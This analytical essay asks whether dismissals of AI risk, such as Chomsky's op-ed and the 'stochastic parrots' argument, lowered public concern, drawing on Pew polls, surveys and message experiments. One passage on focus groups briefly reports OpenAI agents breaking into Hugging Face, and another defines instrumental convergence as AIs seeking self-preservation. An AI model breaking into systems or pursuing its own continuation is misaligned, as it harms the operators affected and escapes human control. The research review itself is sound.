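Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of worried people rose from 40% to 48% among the op-ed's readers and from 38% to 52% among non-readers. The op-ed's effect would be 8 − 14 = −6 percentage points. It might then have reassured some readers even though readers as a group became more worried.

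Nobody appears to have published either kind of study about the op-ed, or an experiment testing whether people fear AI less after hearing that it is "just autocomplete". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that "just next-token predictors" accurately describes the basic mechanism but is a misleading reason to dismiss the models. A model connected to tools can use its predictions to choose actions, so claims about risk should cover the whole system. This is a good reply to the dismissal, but it isn't evidence of how many people the dismissal has convinced.

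### The polls since 2021

The most useful record of public opinion comes from a survey question about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans feel. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results for each year.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
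| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely changed since. The December survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had used it. The op-ed, GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk also came out before the August survey. There was no survey in between, so the effects of these events can't be separated. The question's wording changed only once, between the 2021 and December 2022 surveys, so it doesn't explain the rise.

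If dismissals had calmed the public as a whole, concern should have fallen or at least stayed level. But they could have reassured some people without a visible effect on these figures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of American adults read the op-ed or an article about it, and that it reassured a fifth of them. National concern would then be 0.4 percentage points lower than otherwise, which is within the 2026 survey's margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 points.

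The question is also a poor measure of how many people fear a catastrophe. Someone might be more concerned than excited because they think chatbots are stupid and have to deal with one whenever they call their bank.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down concern about AI by age. Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 percentage points in every age group, which suggests a cause that reached nearly everyone, such as ChatGPT or the heavy news coverage of it. Since then, concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and slipped from 61% to 59% among those 65 and over.

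Party differences give a rough test of whether left-wing sceptics reassured their own side. If they had, concern should have fallen among Democrats compared with Republicans. Instead, between 2023 and June 2025, concern dropped nine points among Republicans and grew among Democrats, leaving the two parties about level at 50% and 51%. The test is rough because most Democrats have probably never read Chomsky on AI, and many other things affect what the parties think of technology.

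Personal experience with chatbots may shape opinion about AI more than anything people read. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Has the AI Revolution Started Yet?* (2024), an early Dutch survey of 1,489 adults, found that only one in ten had used ChatGPT and that having used it was the main predictor of expecting it to do good. But people who already viewed it favorably may have been the first to try it. In the United States, overall concern has stayed level while use has grown.

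Polls about loss of control measure concern about AI danger more directly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people have said they are concerned about it in various polls since 2023. Neither warnings nor dismissals seem to have moved that figure much, though they could have cancelled each other out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want to mobilise the public over AI, and they use the flat trend to argue that warnings about extinction haven't worked.

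Only one study comes close to comparing people who saw more and less of the coverage. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, surveyed a panel of Dutch people several times in 2023 and matched 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October to the outlets each person followed. People who had seen more negative coverage did not come to expect worse effects on society.

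The researchers scored each article by subtracting the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT from the share of positive ones. An article with ten sentences about ChatGPT, two positive and five negative, would score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Sentences calling ChatGPT stupid and sentences calling it dangerous would presumably both count as negative. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the tone of the news had little effect, but it can't show whether dismissals and warnings had opposite effects on public opinion.

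### Reasons for doubting the danger

If the op-ed's argument had spread widely, people who reject the risk of extinction should often say that AI can't cause it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports what such people said in 2023. The research group asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In the new one, 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons by theme. Some people gave more than one reason.

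| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The 5% who said AI wasn't capable were about 17 people, or 1.6% of all respondents. Several concluded that AI can't be dangerous because it can't think. One saw no reason for AI to take over, since it has no real emotions, and another thought it harmless because it can't be conscious.

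Some of the people who said "not yet" also had a low opinion of current models. One wrote that AI is "just taking information and rewriting it", which resembles the op-ed's view, but thought this might change in a few years. Chomsky and his co-authors called the defects of such programs ineradicable. Even if we count everyone who said "not yet" or "not capable", they make up at most 26.6% of those who disagreed, or about 8% of the whole sample.

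People's stated reasons aren't always what persuaded them. Someone who has absorbed the idea that chatbots are feeble might write only that climate change is more urgent. The statement also invited comparisons by mentioning pandemics and nuclear war. Still, the survey gives little evidence that the op-ed's argument was a common reason for rejecting the risk.

The argument is easier to find among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. One respondent wrote that neural networks, including language models, could never produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Another said that current models lack the reasoning needed to produce new knowledge and have no objectives of their own.

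Only 27% of the experts agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least half of the sample thought researchers should be concerned without agreeing that existing methods could produce AGI.

Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety tended to worry least. The survey covered "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the concept well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

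That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The link is also weak. Familiarity with another concept, "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation), had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study.

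### What people think chatbots can do

The public doesn't seem to share the op-ed's view of the models either. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey in which 470 American adults without specialist knowledge rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.6 for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, 1.75 for a group of mostly emotional capacities that also included having intentions and free will, and 1.12 for physical ones. Respondents seemed to think of the models as fairly clever but without a will of their own.

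The experiment also came closest so far to testing the "just a machine" message. Before answering, most participants watched a randomly assigned video of under five minutes that presented language models as nothing more than engineered machines, as tools, or as companions. The companion video raised people's ratings of the models' mental capacities, but the machine video didn't lower them compared with watching no video.

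But the machine video did make people feel somewhat better about language models. Their overall feelings averaged 4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48 for people who saw no video. In a follow-up with 604 people, those who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Neither experiment measured views about danger. A dismissal might reassure people in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

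Americans' expectations about AI and jobs also suggest that they take its abilities seriously. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Some may have expected employers to use chatbots even for work that chatbots do badly, but Pew didn't ask respondents why they expected fewer jobs.

### Experiments with warnings

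Researchers have tested how warnings about AI affect public opinion far more often than how dismissals do. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. They were testing a common complaint, made by Emily Bender and others, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. As Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports, the headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms, which was greater in any case.

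This is strong evidence against the complaint as it applies to ordinary readers, at least in the short term. It also suggests that people can worry more about one AI danger without worrying less about another. A sceptic who wants the public to care about biased software therefore doesn't need to persuade anyone that an AI takeover is impossible.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder form of the sceptics' message, that writers should stop describing AI in human terms. Participants read articles that were almost the same except for their use of human-like wording. Some read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI,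 on safety testing or on AI's effect on society.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they hadn't. The results were inconclusive on whether views about humans losing control of AI had changed, even though the articles were about dangers of that kind.

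Among the 815 people in the study, a text's argument seemed to matter more than its wording. Experiments in the United States and Germany have likewise found that people support or trust AI more after reading about it as progress than after reading about it as a threat. These findings are the best argument that dismissals had some effect. If reading a set of alarming articles in one sitting can change people's views, a confident article by a famous intellectual might too. But the experiments measured opinions within minutes of reading, and people who read the op-ed in March 2023 soon had many other articles to read.

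Such results can easily look bigger than they are, as a live event in March 2026 shows. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared answers from 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%.

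The average rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants had to choose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). Most participants (61%) gave the same answer both times. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results.

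Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. These groups are tiny, but it makes sense that newcomers would be the easiest to persuade. Nearly everyone was new to ChatGPT in March 2023, so that was a good time for a dismissal to change people's minds, if one ever could.

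### Who people believe

Trust in the speaker may also affect how people take warnings and dismissals. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, by Walter, Ophir and colleagues, used a national panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists scored 2.97 and climate scientists 3.62 on a five-point scale of trustworthiness, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*.

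AI scientists got their worst scores on unintended consequences, 2.26 in 2024 and 2.33 in 2025. A low score means people think the research is causing such consequences. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that views did not significantly improve as AI became more familiar. Political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in views of AI, compared with 31% for climate science.

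People who distrust AI scientists might discount their warnings and listen more readily to an outsider such as Chomsky. But many of them distrust AI scientists because they think the research is already doing damage, and an op-ed about grammar is unlikely to reassure them. Researchers could test whether the speaker's identity matters by showing people the same dismissal under the name of a linguist, an engineer or a company head, but nobody seems to have done so.

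The closest evidence comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026, though they tested warnings rather than dismissals. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to either group. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident.

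Engagious gives no sample sizes or measurements, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result is still plausible, because someone who thinks AI can't do such things has little reason to believe a company head who says it will, but has to account for an example of AI doing them.

Fear of extinction may not be the best way to win support for regulation, however. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives, all of which could be true of people who have never read a sceptic.

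### Politics and policy

There appears to be no documented case of a legislator or official citing the op-ed, or the argument that language models are "stochastic parrots", as a reason not to regulate AI. This is only weak evidence that they had no influence, since politicians rarely say where they got their opinions. An adviser who set aside a safety proposal after reading the op-ed could have mattered more than thousands of other readers, and opinion polls would not show it.

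*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that the finding about individuals by Hoes, Gilardi and colleagues leaves open what happens inside institutions, where funding and regulators' attention are limited. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential agendas for governing AI have made its documented harms less visible. On their account, the warnings influenced policy more than the dismissals did.

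Even a dismissal that persuaded people might not have reduced support for regulation. In the July focus groups, participants backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch". People can want all of these because they worry about privacy, children or jobs.

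Writers on the political left usually cite the weakness of language models to demand more control over companies. The Jacobin article and Timnit Gebru's interview, both from 2026, are examples, and neither told readers to relax. Gebru's argument could still make people on the left take the risk of an AI takeover less seriously, because she presents talk of it as serving the companies.

Chomsky deserves little credit or blame for any effect dismissals had on public opinion. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper came out two years before his op-ed, and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, thought the op-ed was largely wrong. The case that dismissals reduced the general public's fear of AI is therefore weak. It is somewhat stronger for AI experts and left-wing critics of the industry, since some people in both groups make similar arguments. But the experts may have reached their views through their own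 work, and the critics had their own argument before Chomsky and his co-authors wrote theirs.
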